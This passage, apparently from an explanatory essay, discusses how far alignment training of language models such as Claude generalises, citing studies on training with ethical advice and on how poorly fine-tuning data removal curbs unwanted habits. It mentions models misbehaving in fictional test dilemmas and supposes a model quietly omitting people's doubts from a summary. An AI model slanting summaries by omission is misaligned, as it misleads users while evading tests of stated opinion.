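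Anthropic's research gives mixed evidence on how far such training generalises. In "Teaching Claude Why", published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This almost eliminated misbehaviour on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that a model is more likely to apply a norm widely if its training includes the reasons for it.

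Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in a December 2026 piece for Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that one kind of training carried over poorly. But neither account concerned political neutrality, so it remains uncertain how far reticence carries from one task to another.

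Google DeepMind's researchers report that removing examples of an unwanted habit from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who deletes every opinionated answer might still end up with an opinionated model.

If post-training carries over poorly to tasks it didn't cover, the influence of pretraining should be easiest to find in those tasks. A model that gives no opinion on a council's decision about a pool might still leave out residents' doubts when it summarises the meeting. Most political tests measure stated opinions and would miss this omission. But two models built on the same base differed markedly in which sources they preferred, so post-training can affect such habits too.
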